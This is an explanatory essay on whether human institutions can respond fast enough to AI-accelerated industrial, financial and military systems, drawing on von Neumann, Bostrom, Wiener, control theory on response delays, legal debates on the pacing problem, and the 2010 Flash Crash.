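# Whether human institutions can keep pace with AI-driven industrial and military systems

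## The argument that the danger lies in acceleration and not in one weapon

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in stock exchanges, military headquarters, software companies and factories. In many of these places it acts too fast, and on too many cases at once, for the people responsible to follow. Laws, agencies, armies, companies and treaties exist partly to catch and correct mistakes, but they work only as fast as meetings, hearings and votes allow. Can they still do that job when the systems they oversee run at computer speed and grow as fast as automated industry can build them?

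Civilisational risk is the risk of harm so wide and lasting that organised human society collapses, or people permanently lose the ability to steer it. Most wars and depressions are not harmful enough to qualify, because the societies that suffer them still function well enough to recover. An institution is any lasting arrangement by which people decide and correct things together, such as a court, a regulator, a military command, a company, a market rule or a treaty body. Correcting decisions matters as much as making them, because a command that can launch an operation but cannot call it back in time offers little protection.

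John von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in June 1955, gave an answer that people still quote in arguments about AI. Von Neumann was a Budapest-born mathematician who had co-written the founding book of game theory, designed early electronic computers and taken a seat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. According to Antikythera's *Interlude No Perfect Heroes or Villains*, he had advocated a pre-emptive strike on the Soviet Union in 1950. The essay appeared in the American business magazine Fortune, in a series on the "fabulous future" of America in 1980. According to The Free Press, the other contributors included the politician Adlai Stevenson and Chief Justice Earl Warren, and were mostly cheerful. Fortune's editors credited von Neumann with "constructive pessimism".

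He argued that the danger came from the speed of progress, the likelihood that progress would speed up further, and the fact that its effects had reached a global scale, rather than from any one invention, including the atomic bomb. He based this conclusion on five premises, some stronger than others.

### Why faster machines produced bigger operations

Von Neumann began with the industrial revolution, which brought cheaper energy, easier control of human actions and faster communications, each making the other two more effective. In his account, the result was mostly that things happened over a wider area, not that they happened sooner. He wrote that human reaction times, habits and other facts of physiology and psychology fix most time scales, and technology did not change these. A merchant with a telegraph still needed a night to think over a deal, but he could now have deals running on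 three continents. States, firms and markets therefore grew, while the pace at which people ran them stayed roughly the same.

Von Neumann offered no measurements for this claim, and exceptions are easy to find, since a telegram arrives sooner than a letter. The claim holds up better for whole operations, where the slowest part sets the pace and was usually a person. He also limited it to "most time scales" and described an important exception himself. Trade and politics still moved at a human pace, but weapons had begun to move faster. A British admiral in the First World War could lose an empire in an afternoon. By 1955, von Neumann thought, a minor invention or feint in nuclear weapons could decide a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure. In *Defense in Atomic War*, a short piece on military science, he argued that a defender who has an answer to each of the enemy's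 fifty tricks still loses unless he can give it "almost at the very instant they occur".

Von Neumann's next premise explains why the friction produced by larger operations had not been fatal. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, he argued, technology could always spread into more territory and across larger political units, and this absorbed the major tensions. He called this room for expansion a safety factor, but he did not say which tensions he meant or show how expansion relieved them, and this is the least supported of his five premises. It also describes safety only for the expanding powers and leaves out the people already living in the territory. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that the inventions behind European ocean travel and conquest destroyed civilisations in the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

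Von Neumann saw the first signs in war that countries were running out of geographic room. By 1940 the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to survive a major military defeat, and only Russia could take one without collapsing. He thought aircraft and communications would soon have made even Russia too small, and that nuclear weapons merely finished the process. He expected existing nations to become as unstable in war before long as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. His other evidence was that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit.

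This premise still holds as a statement about physics, and the remark on carbon dioxide looks more convincing now than it can have in 1955. But the premise proves less than von Neumann needed. He had described the world as both "undersized and underorganized", and only the size is beyond human control. People can still make better treaties on a planet of fixed area, and von Neumann himself expected to need "new political forms and procedures". Once expansion can no longer relieve the tensions, political organization has to relieve more of them.

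### Lions and lambs

The most quoted part of the essay argues that a technique's usefulness and its danger are linked. Reactors and bombs belong to one family of techniques, and anyone who learned enough to steer the climate for farmers would also have learned enough to wage war with it. Von Neumann wrote that the more useful a technique could be, the more it could also destabilise, which is a stronger claim than the familiar remark that tools have two uses. He thought useful and harmful techniques lie so close together everywhere that one can never "separate the lions from the lambs". His evidence was military secrecy, a long and laborious attempt at that separation, which worked for perhaps five years at a time.

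Beneficial and dangerous knowledge are hard to separate at the level of whole sciences, but easier to separate at the level of particular techniques. Bostrom's example is laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could take less energy and a smaller plant. It might make nuclear power slightly cheaper and nuclear weapons much easier to build, and he sees no difficulty in discouraging it. His broader principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous techniques, speed up protective ones, and try to have the protection arrive first. Applying it takes only a rough judgement about which of two projects to fund, not a clean line between good and bad knowledge. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) draws a similar boundary in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observing that societies ban leaded petrol and asbestos but leave alone the basic research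 from which such products come.

### Bans, and one that worked

Von Neumann concluded that banning a technology would not solve the problem, because useful and harmful techniques are too closely mixed. The sciences depend on one another so heavily that in the long run only an end to all technological progress would hold back any part of it. Rivals also have a reason to cheat on a ban when the technique has military value, so enforcement must be worldwide. A body strong enough to enforce the ban could exist only after nations had settled their quarrels. Above all, he thought an industrial civilisation would not accept a prohibition on invention unless the disasters it feared had already happened. He would have preferred to abolish war, but he remembered that the revulsion against it after 1918 had lasted less than twenty years. He thought people would instead have to rely on "a long sequence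 of small, correct decisions". Proposals to pause AI development meet much the same objections today.

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence against him. Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators, air conditioners, fire extinguishers and aerosol cans. These gases destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. Governments adopted a framework treaty in Vienna in 1985 and the Protocol, which set concrete obligations, on 16 September 1987. Every state has since ratified the Protocol. *Fény az alagút végén* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Infostart, cites the World Meteorological Organization's figure that 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances are now out of use.

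The atmosphere has responded slowly. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the amount of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and has since fallen by about a third relative to levels before the hole appeared. If current policies stay in place, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 values by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. In its latest ozone bulletin, WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit of 36.7 million tons compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010.

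The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence for or against the treaty. Warm spells in the stratosphere helped to shrink the 2025 hole, and the 2026 hole was about 5 million square kilometres larger than average after a sharp cooling over the South Pole, according to the Portuguese-language report *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026). The main evidence for the treaty is the decades-long fall in ozone-depleting chemicals.

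This is a serious problem for von Neumann's claim about enforcement. The ban held even though in 1987 there was no world authority, nations had not settled their quarrels, and the Cold War was still on. But it was also a fairly easy case. The Protocol banned products without restricting chemistry itself. CFCs gave no army an edge over another, so a government that complied lost little to one that cheated. They also mattered only modestly to the economy. Bostrom imagines a world in which CFCs had been useful on a far greater scale while their damage to the climate built up unnoticed. A treaty banning them in that world is much harder to imagine succeeding. Carbon dioxide is close to a real example, and when he wrote in 2019, efforts to cut emissions had achieved little worldwide.

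Nuclear weapons, the case von Neumann had most in mind, have been only partly controlled. Nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows no private group ever has. Bostrom gives treaties part of the credit. The rest is luck, because weapons-grade material happens to be very hard to make. Nielsen recounts that the American bomb designer Ted Taylor thought a crude weapon was alarmingly simple to build for anyone who already had the plutonium. Since the knowledge had spread, preventing more groups from getting the bomb depended on controlling the material. But the two superpowers kept their own weapons. Their stockpiles reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

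So the premise is too broad. Countries can jointly ban a product when they can see its harm, can live without it and would give up no military advantage. The more a technology resembles electricity or computing, which are widely useful and decisive in war, the better von Neumann's pessimism fits it.

The ozone story also supports the other half of his premise, about small decisions. The gases that replaced CFCs also warmed the climate, so governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to phase those down too. WMO counts 164 parties to the amendment and expects it to avoid up to half a degree Celsius of warming by the end of the century. The ban has depended on continual correction, but over a very long period. Antarctic ozone is expected to recover 79 years after the original treaty was signed.

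### The forecasts

Von Neumann's boldest forecasts were poor. He wrote that within a few decades people might pay no more for energy than they do for air, and that the chemical industry might then be the main user of coal and oil. He thought people would probably also begin to intervene in the climate within a few decades, on a scale hard to imagine, and that the science needed to predict the results was nearly ready. He discussed melting ice fields by spreading dark material over them, at about the cost of building a railway system. None of this happened by 1980 or has happened since.

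These misses damage the argument somewhat. Free energy and weather control were two of his main examples of the acceleration that would overwhelm political life, and because neither arrived, political life had more time than he predicted. That is a reason for caution about current predictions that a technology will outrun all institutions within twenty years. But the five premises do not depend on which technology causes the acceleration, and he warned that most first guesses about such changes turn out wrong. Nielsen returned to the essay in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) and reads it as a general argument whose examples happen to date from 1955.

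Von Neumann had no doubt that people would use computers for industrial control, logistics and economic planning, and this forecast proved correct. The machines he described had up to 10,000 vacuum tubes, carried out millions of preplanned actions a second and made only a few errors a day or week. Elsewhere he estimated that total computing capacity had nearly doubled every year since 1945, which is roughly a thousandfold increase in a decade.

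### What automation does to the human pace

He did not connect these machines with his opening premise. Connecting them supports an inference that changes the argument. If faster technology used to produce larger operations rather than quicker ones because people set the tempo, that pattern should end wherever people stop setting it. Once a machine notices, decides and acts, human reaction time no longer limits the operation, which can become larger and quicker at once.

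Von Neumann never named a second safety factor, which was that the people who might correct a large operation worked at about the same speed as the people running it. Every large operation had to wait for people, so although a ministry could be slow, the industry it oversaw was slow too. Automation lets the operation run without that wait, but correcting it still takes as long as before. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a closely related point about machines and their human overseers in 1960.

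How much AI can accelerate an activity depends on what else is slow. Concrete still has to set and crops still have to grow. Nielsen considers a version of this objection about research: science relies on many facts that someone must observe, some of them over long periods, so an army of artificial geniuses might help less than one would think. He thinks artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would clear many of today's bottlenecks and then run into new ones. The same seems true of other activities. Automation should speed up an activity until something other than human thought limits it. That limit is very far off in a market but may be close on a building site.

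### Whether past survival is a reason for hope

Von Neumann ruled out bans and cure-alls but ended with cautious hope. He wrote that humanity had faced similar tests before and seemed to have "a congenital ability to come through, after varying amounts of trouble". He declined to give a recipe, saying only that people would need patience, flexibility and intelligence.

History gives some reason to hope that institutions will adapt. Population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen greatly over the last two centuries. Institutions did adapt, though often after the damage was done. But this record comes from survivors. It leaves out peoples who met a technology they could not withstand, and a species that had failed completely would have nobody left to record it. Bostrom writes that no invention has yet destroyed the civilisation that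 made it because "we have just been lucky." The near-misses with nuclear weapons lend his explanation some support.

The hope is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay. If industrial societies got through their earlier tests because they had open territory, and that territory is gone, then those tests are weak evidence about the next one. Automation makes the evidence weaker still, because the earlier tests all happened at human speed. Nielsen agrees that humanity has handled the problems technology creates surprisingly well, and says he would leave the matter to future generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon. He worries that the problems may start to arrive faster.

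### Bostrom's urn

Von Neumann's argument does not require any single invention to be fatal, whereas Bostrom starts from the possibility that one could be. He pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. As an example of a black ball, he imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret for long, and once it was known, a few hundred malicious or deranged people acting separately could have destroyed a few hundred cities.

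Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no mechanism reliably solves global problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. Devastation is still a less severe threshold than civilisational risk as defined above, since a society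 might recover from it. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and thinks only that nobody should be confident it is false.

He distinguishes several ways for it to come true:

| Bostrom's name for the case | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with the will to commit it are enough |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking first, or by running some other enormous risk |
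| Worse global warming | Very many people each do a little harm for a small private gain, and the sum is devastating |
| Surprising strangelets | A technology carries a hidden flaw, and careful, well-meaning people set it off |

Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) opens with a historical case similar to the hidden flaw. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction, and it did. Because of that mistake, the test poisoned islanders and a fishing crew. Bostrom worries about the same sort of mistake in a calculation on which everything depends.

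The two arguments disagree about what slowing down would achieve. If one technology is ruinous in itself, as Bostrom's black ball is, slower development only delays its discovery, though the delay may allow better defences. In von Neumann's picture, ruin can come from developing technologies faster than political life can absorb them, even if none is ruinous alone, so a slower pace would be a large part of the cure, if anyone could bring it about. The cases in Bostrom's table that involve first strikes and accumulated small harms come closest to von Neumann's, because the danger comes more from the incentives around a technology than from its destructive force.

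They agree on a good deal. Neither believes that people can stop technology in general, and Bostrom thinks that doing so would itself be a catastrophe because it would mean permanent stagnation. Both see the world's poor organisation as the weak point, and both worry that there may be too little time to act. Bostrom notes that international agreements take time to explain, negotiate and set up, and that one reluctant country can delay them for decades, while the time between a danger becoming plain and protection being needed could be short. Protection might even be needed before the danger is plain, if people can deny the danger or if explaining it would spread dangerous knowledge.

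Bostrom and von Neumann differ widely on the remedy. Bostrom concludes that only very effective preventive policing and strong global governance would protect against the whole range of cases, and that some of these measures would have to exist before anyone could see the need for them. He sketches a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors around the clock, and estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than one per cent of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could serve a tyrant, and he does not say whether the protection would be worth it. Von Neumann thought that any search for "automatically safe channels" for progress would end in frustration, and he trusted day-to-day judgement instead.

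Nielsen argues that no ordinary test can settle the vulnerable world hypothesis, because it concerns all possible future technologies in every combination. One can equally hold what he calls the friendly world hypothesis, that ruin is not nearly inevitable even under weak government, and he suspects that people's choice between the two depends largely on their professional training. Von Neumann's version is easier to check, because one can take a particular kind of trouble and compare how fast it grows with how long the people responsible take to stop it. His small correct decisions can be enough when those people have years to act, as with the ozone layer, but any protection against harm that is complete before they can decide has to be in place already.

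## How a delayed response loses control

Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine may finish its task before people understand it, so their criticism comes "long after it is relevant". He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. He was responding to the common reassurance that people can always step in and change what a computer does because they built it.

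Wiener's evidence was modest and came from checkers programs that learned from past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. They were not more intelligent than their programmers in general, and Wiener thought the brain would stay ahead at the higher levels of logic for a long time. But an overseer can lose control of a machine that is faster only at the task in hand. Wiener compared the overseer to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react and brake.

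He then wrote that human action is a feedback action, meaning that it uses information about what a system has done to change what the system does next. It can fail for lack of either power or information. A patient with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he falls over as surely as a paralysed man because he gets no signals about the position of his limbs. Similarly, someone with a working off switch cannot control a machine without knowing when to press it.

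Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It keeps making bottles that nobody will buy, and the unsaleable stock may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped it at any time. Because output is steady, his loss is proportional to the delay, and finding out after three months would have halved it. Delay does far more damage when the problem feeds its own growth, as a fire or an epidemic does.

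### The longest delay a controller can survive

Wiener's paper has no equations, but control theory has a standard one for this situation. Let x be how far something has strayed from where people want it, in either direction, such as the tilt of a stick on an open palm. Then

x′(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − d)

The left side is how fast x is changing at time t. The first term on the right is the problem's own growth. Without correction, x grows at the rate a, with a constant doubling time of about 0.69/a. The second term is the controller's correction, which acts with strength k against the value x had a time d earlier. The response delay, d, is the time from the start of a problem to the moment a correction takes effect, including noticing, deciding and acting.

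With no delay, any push stronger than the growth (k greater than a) brings x back to zero. With a delay, the controller can fail in two ways. If k is no greater than a, the correction never overcomes the growth. If k is too large, the controller keeps pushing against an old reading after x has returned to zero, and x overshoots. The correction for the overshoot also comes late, and each swing is bigger than the one before. Only values of k between these two extremes work, and that range narrows as the delay gets longer.

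To find where they run out, take the borderline case in which x swings for ever without growing or shrinking, so that x = cos(ωt), where ω is the speed of the swing. Putting this into the equation gives two conditions:

a = k cos(ωd) and ω = k sin(ωd)

Dividing the second by the first and rearranging gives

a × d = ωd / tan(ωd)

An angle between zero and a right angle is always smaller than its tangent, so the border always lies at a value of a × d below 1, however strong the push. It approaches 1 as k falls toward a. If a × d is 1 or more, no k works. Engineers had long known that a given controller can fail when its orders arrive late. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* that past a certain delay every controller of this kind fails, a stronger result that they say nobody had written out explicitly.

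The delay must be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times, which means the problem must grow by less than a factor of about 2.7 before the response takes effect. That allows about 17 months for a problem that doubles every year and about six weeks for one that doubles every month. An institution that needs five years to respond can control only problems that take more than about three and a half years to double.

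These are ceilings, and a controller near the ceiling is in poor shape, because it can push only slightly harder than the trouble grows and x takes a very long time to come down. Kunisch and Rodrigues also show that the tolerable delay falls steadily as the push gets stronger. Their formula gives these values:

| Strength of the push, compared with the growth rate | Longest delay, in doubling times | Longest delay if the trouble doubles yearly |
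|---|---|---|
| Barely stronger | 1.44 | 17 months |
| 1.5 times | 1.09 | 13 months |
| 2 times | 0.87 | 10 months |
| 5 times | 0.40 | 5 months |
| 10 times | 0.21 | 2½ months |

So an institution cannot make up for responding late by responding more harshly. A harsh response to old information is worse than a mild one, and once the information is old enough, both are useless.

### Balancing a stick

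A telescopic pointer is fairly easy to balance on the hand when extended and very hard when shortened, because a short stick falls faster while the person's reaction time stays the same. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, use 0.3 seconds as a typical delay between seeing the stick move and correcting it. On a stick a quarter as long, errors grow at twice the rate. Because the growth compounds, an error that would double on the long stick in 0.3 seconds would quadruple on the short one.

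They also found that balancing is harder when the person watches a point low on the stick, because the stick can swing while that point seems to stay still. The hand is as quick and strong as before, but the information guiding it is worse, much as in Wiener's ataxia patient.

A real stick has momentum, so its equation differs slightly from the one above. *To react or not to react?* (2014) describes a simulated stick so heavily damped that its tilt grows exactly as x does. During the delay, the tilt increases by a factor of e^(a × d), where e is about 2.7. As long as a × d is small, the delay only makes the swings a little wider. Slowness is therefore not a problem in itself. If a ministry takes two years to act on something that doubles every twenty years, that thing will have grown by only 7 per cent when the action takes effect.

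### What the equation leaves out

Growth in the equation has no limit, but real growth does, and that can change what losing control looks like. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) models a population whose members profit from behaviour that an institution punishes, where the punishment depends on how common the behaviour was some time earlier. Without a delay, the population always settled down. Past a critical delay, it swung between outbreaks and crackdowns, though the swings stayed within bounds. The critical delay was shorter when the institution switched more abruptly from tolerance to punishment.

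Itkin then simulated 240 agents on a network. When agents misbehaved whenever the institution's alarm was low, runs were stable without a delay, but 96 per cent went into large swings once the delay reached eight steps. Agents with fixed habits never produced such swings. Agents that learned from past punishment produced them in 66 per cent of runs at a delay of 20 steps, though many of their runs were unsteady even without a delay. The finding suggests that the people under control matter as much as the controller, and that a lag becomes a crisis when people quickly exploit slack enforcement. However, it comes from a simulation, and Itkin calls the simplified equation behind it a caricature. Swings that stay bounded may also do intolerable harm, as an epidemic can even though it is limited by the number of people it can infect.

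The equation also assumes that the controller can only push back in proportion to what it saw, but some problems can be stopped completely. The owner of the bottle factory only needed to stop the line once. In such cases, the 1.44 limit does not determine whether people can end the problem, but the harm they suffer first still depends on how much it grows during the delay. A problem that doubles monthly is 64 times its original size after six months.

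Finally, the controller in the equation responds to a single quantity and does not forecast. Real institutions inspect factories before they open, follow several warning signs at once and keep track of which of their own orders have yet to take effect. These practices help them tolerate longer delays than the equation allows. The figures of 17 months and six weeks are best used to judge whether an institution can manage purely by reacting.

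### Four remedies

Since a × d must be less than 1, the two remedies are to shorten the delay and to slow the growth, which are mathematically interchangeable. Suppose a problem doubles every year and the response takes five years. People could cut the response time to under 17 months, stretch the doubling time to over three and a half years, or do some of each. For example, a response time of two and a half years would be enough if the problem doubled no faster than about every 21 months.

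In practice, the choice between the two remedies matters because different people have to make the sacrifice. Slowing the growth reduces the gains of whoever profits from it, while shortening the delay means giving up the deliberation, appeals and second opinions that made the response slow. A machine could detect the trouble and act on it, but people would then have to oversee that machine, with the same response delay as before. Wiener warned that the users of any machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

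The third remedy is prediction. The controller estimates the present state, runs a model forward by the length of the delay, adds the effect of its own orders still on the way, and acts on the result. Kunisch and Rodrigues design their controller this way. If the forecast is perfect, the delay drops out of the equation, and any push stronger than the growth works again, however late it arrives.

Forecast errors grow along with the trouble being forecast. An error in measuring its present size doubles with every doubling time that passes before the response takes effect, so a five-year forecast of something that doubles yearly multiplies the error by 32. Errors in the estimated growth rate also matter. If the forecaster believes the doubling time is twelve months but it is actually ten, the trouble after five years will be 64 times its present size rather than the predicted 32.

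Better design cannot remove this problem. Leong and Doyle prove that in the worst case a controller magnifies measurement errors by at least e^(a × d), where a is the system's growth rate and d is the delay, whatever method it uses. For a person balancing a light stick 1.5 metres long, their formula gives a factor of about 2.6, and for a stick a quarter as long, more than 6. Prediction can therefore substitute for a fast response only where people measure well and already understand how the system grows. Slow institutions need prediction most when the delay spans many doublings, but it is also least reliable then.

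The fourth remedy is to cap the damage, which doesn't require anyone to react quickly or see far ahead. The bottle factory's owner could have wired the line to stop when the warehouse was full. He would still have learned about the market six months late, but he would have lost only one warehouse of bottles. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which automatically pause trading when prices move past a set limit. Someone has to know what to cap and set the limit beforehand, at a level people can recover from. Caps are also crude, and will sometimes stop a line whose bottles were about to sell.

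### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Lawyers call a version of this worry the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions meant to govern it. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) quotes the writer Larry Downes's statement that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". The claim is now common in writing about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). In *The Moral Check*, for instance, Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) contrast exponential AI capability with linear oversight, and conclude that developers need checks that automatically block a release when it fails a critical safety condition.

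Technology advancing faster than institutions is not enough to show that control will be lost. A chip can double in speed every two years without doubling the number of people it harms, and what matters for control is how quickly the harm doubles. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and the means of governing them, but concedes that a widening gap does not by itself show inadequate control, let alone catastrophe. Judging either requires looking at what the systems may do, what could follow, and whether anyone can intervene effectively.

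In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a harder problem. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded in the economy, and so many people have an interest in keeping it, that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car, whose design and use were still easy to change in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause. In terms of the equation, by the time the controller can measure the effects, it can no longer push hard enough to correct them. Collingridge's dilemma particularly threatens prediction, which needs knowledge of the effects before anyone has it. He advised people to stop trying to forecast better and to prefer decisions they can reverse.

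Control has nevertheless caught up in many cases. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the environmental and safety record of the preceding forty years, finds that the dilemma is real but much less crippling than its strongest versions imply. Regulators can predict the harm from an unfamiliar engine without understanding the engine itself, because its exhaust is ordinary chemistry. Countries cleaned up cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road. In the United States, estimated yearly deaths from the pollution of coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. The harms of nuclear power and civil aviation are harder to predict, and the successful remedy there was closer to a cap, with layers of redundant protection that stop a failure from spreading.

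The article adds that catching up late counts as success only if nature does not collapse in the meantime. It also finds that control was slowest where people first had to discover how the harm occurred, as with smog and the ozone layer, and where the technology was a loose set of capabilities with many uses, a category in which it includes artificial intelligence.

Several legal scholars think it is misleading to describe law and technology as being in a race. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects that this treats their progress as if it could be measured on the same track. She finds four problems behind the complaint that law cannot keep up. A new activity may need a special law, or it may be unclear how an existing law applies to it. An existing law may also cover too much or too little, or rest on a premise that is no longer true. Only some of these problems call for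 new legislation, and a court can often settle an unclear rule. *Technology Law*, an online textbook that Rebecca Crootof co-wrote, argues that people study the few inventions that existing law cannot handle and forget the great majority that it absorbs "with little fuss". A new model of Honda Civic, for example, does not need a new speed limit. The book accepts that the time for decisive action may be short, because both law and technology become harder to change as they settle.

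Some lags are choices. In *Does Technology Drive Law?*, Jones (2017) compares how two countries with almost identical patent statutes treated the OncoMouse, a mouse genetically engineered to develop cancer. The United States patented it and Canada refused, so technology alone cannot have dictated the legal result. Climate change is a clearer failure of will. Scientists have known the basic mechanism for over a century and had confirmed its likely importance two or three decades before governments took it up, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, which attributes most of the later controversy to interests opposed to controls.

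This objection changes the remedy more than the diagnosis. Carbon dioxide accumulates at the same rate whether a government is ignorant, slow or unwilling, and the response delay includes the time spent refusing to decide. But faster procedures and better forecasts will not help a legislature that does not want to act or ignores the forecasts it has. Anyone who blames the pace of technology should first check how long the institution took to act once it had the facts and authority it needed.

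Other critics think hurrying is the greater danger. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that inventions from the printing press to ChatGPT have repeatedly provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation that protects established firms and soon fits badly. The American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a fair example of a poorly fitting rule. Congress passed it in 1986 against people who broke into sensitive computers and extended it in 1996 to almost any machine on the internet, and the courts have only recently narrowed it again. Correcting a bad rule also involves a response delay, which in this case lasted decades. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) is more hopeful about revision. It points to amendment, repeal and interpretation as ways to keep law current, but expects the pacing problem to return with AI systems very different from those now in use.

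Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that a legislature gains something by waiting, because rewriting the rules for every innovation risks getting them wrong. That is often true, but how much a harm grows during the wait depends on its doubling time. If legislators spend a year learning about a harm that doubles every ten years, it grows by 7 per cent, which is a small increase to accept for a better law. A harm that doubles every month would be 4,096 times larger after that year, unless something else had stopped it first.

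## Stock markets that move faster than traders can react

Financial markets are the best-documented test of these ideas. Computers took over most trading long before AI reached other industries, and exchanges keep records that let investigators reconstruct a failure second by second. Algorithms handled 92 per cent of US share volume in 2019, according to a figure cited in *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025). The fastest algorithms belong to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold anything for long.

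### The crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, amid worries about European government debt. Shortly after 2.40 pm in New York, the main indices dropped another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. This "Flash Crash" briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in value, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint account that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

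The report's summary, reprinted in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), begins with a mutual fund company's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund started selling at 2.32 pm to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the program finished in 20 minutes. When the fund had earlier made a sale of similar size partly by hand, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

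High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, but they never hold much, and by 2.41 pm they were selling too. With few other buyers, they began trading contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The fund's program tied its sales to trading volume, so these trades made it sell faster even though hardly any new buyers had arrived. The E-mini fell 3 per cent in four minutes and then another 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds. By then the standing offers to buy it came to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

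At 2.45 pm and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that the safeguard acts when a chain of automatic orders would push the price more than six index points. Traders can still enter, change or withdraw orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading restarts. When the E-mini reopened, its price steadied, and by 3.08 pm it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

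One episode cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery. But the fund's program, the original seller, kept selling until about 2.51 pm, while prices were rising. The recovery therefore depended on buyers coming back, and the pause gave them a moment to do so.

Other pauses made matters worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far. Each firm had good reason to stop and check its data, but when many stopped at once, some shares had no real buyers left. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder quotes as low as one cent. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in some falling shares, but brokers' systems sent the orders to other exchanges that had not slowed. Less than two minutes after New York slowed trading in shares of the consulting firm Accenture, they traded at one cent,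 according to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange.

### The dispute over the cause

Eric Hunsader, who ran the market-data firm Nanex, told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the fund's sale was a red herring. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) recounts Nanex's finding that most of the fund's trades came after the market had hit bottom. The regulators' figures support this, since the fund had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2.45 pm. Nanex also said that the fund had only waited for buyers to come to it, but later research cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that half of the fund's orders accepted whatever price was on offer.

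Kirilenko and colleagues had confidential records of every E-mini trade on that day and the three before it. They found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash just as they had on the earlier days. Together with slower middlemen, these traders never held more than 6,000 contracts, too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The market could therefore fail without any malfunction by the fast traders.

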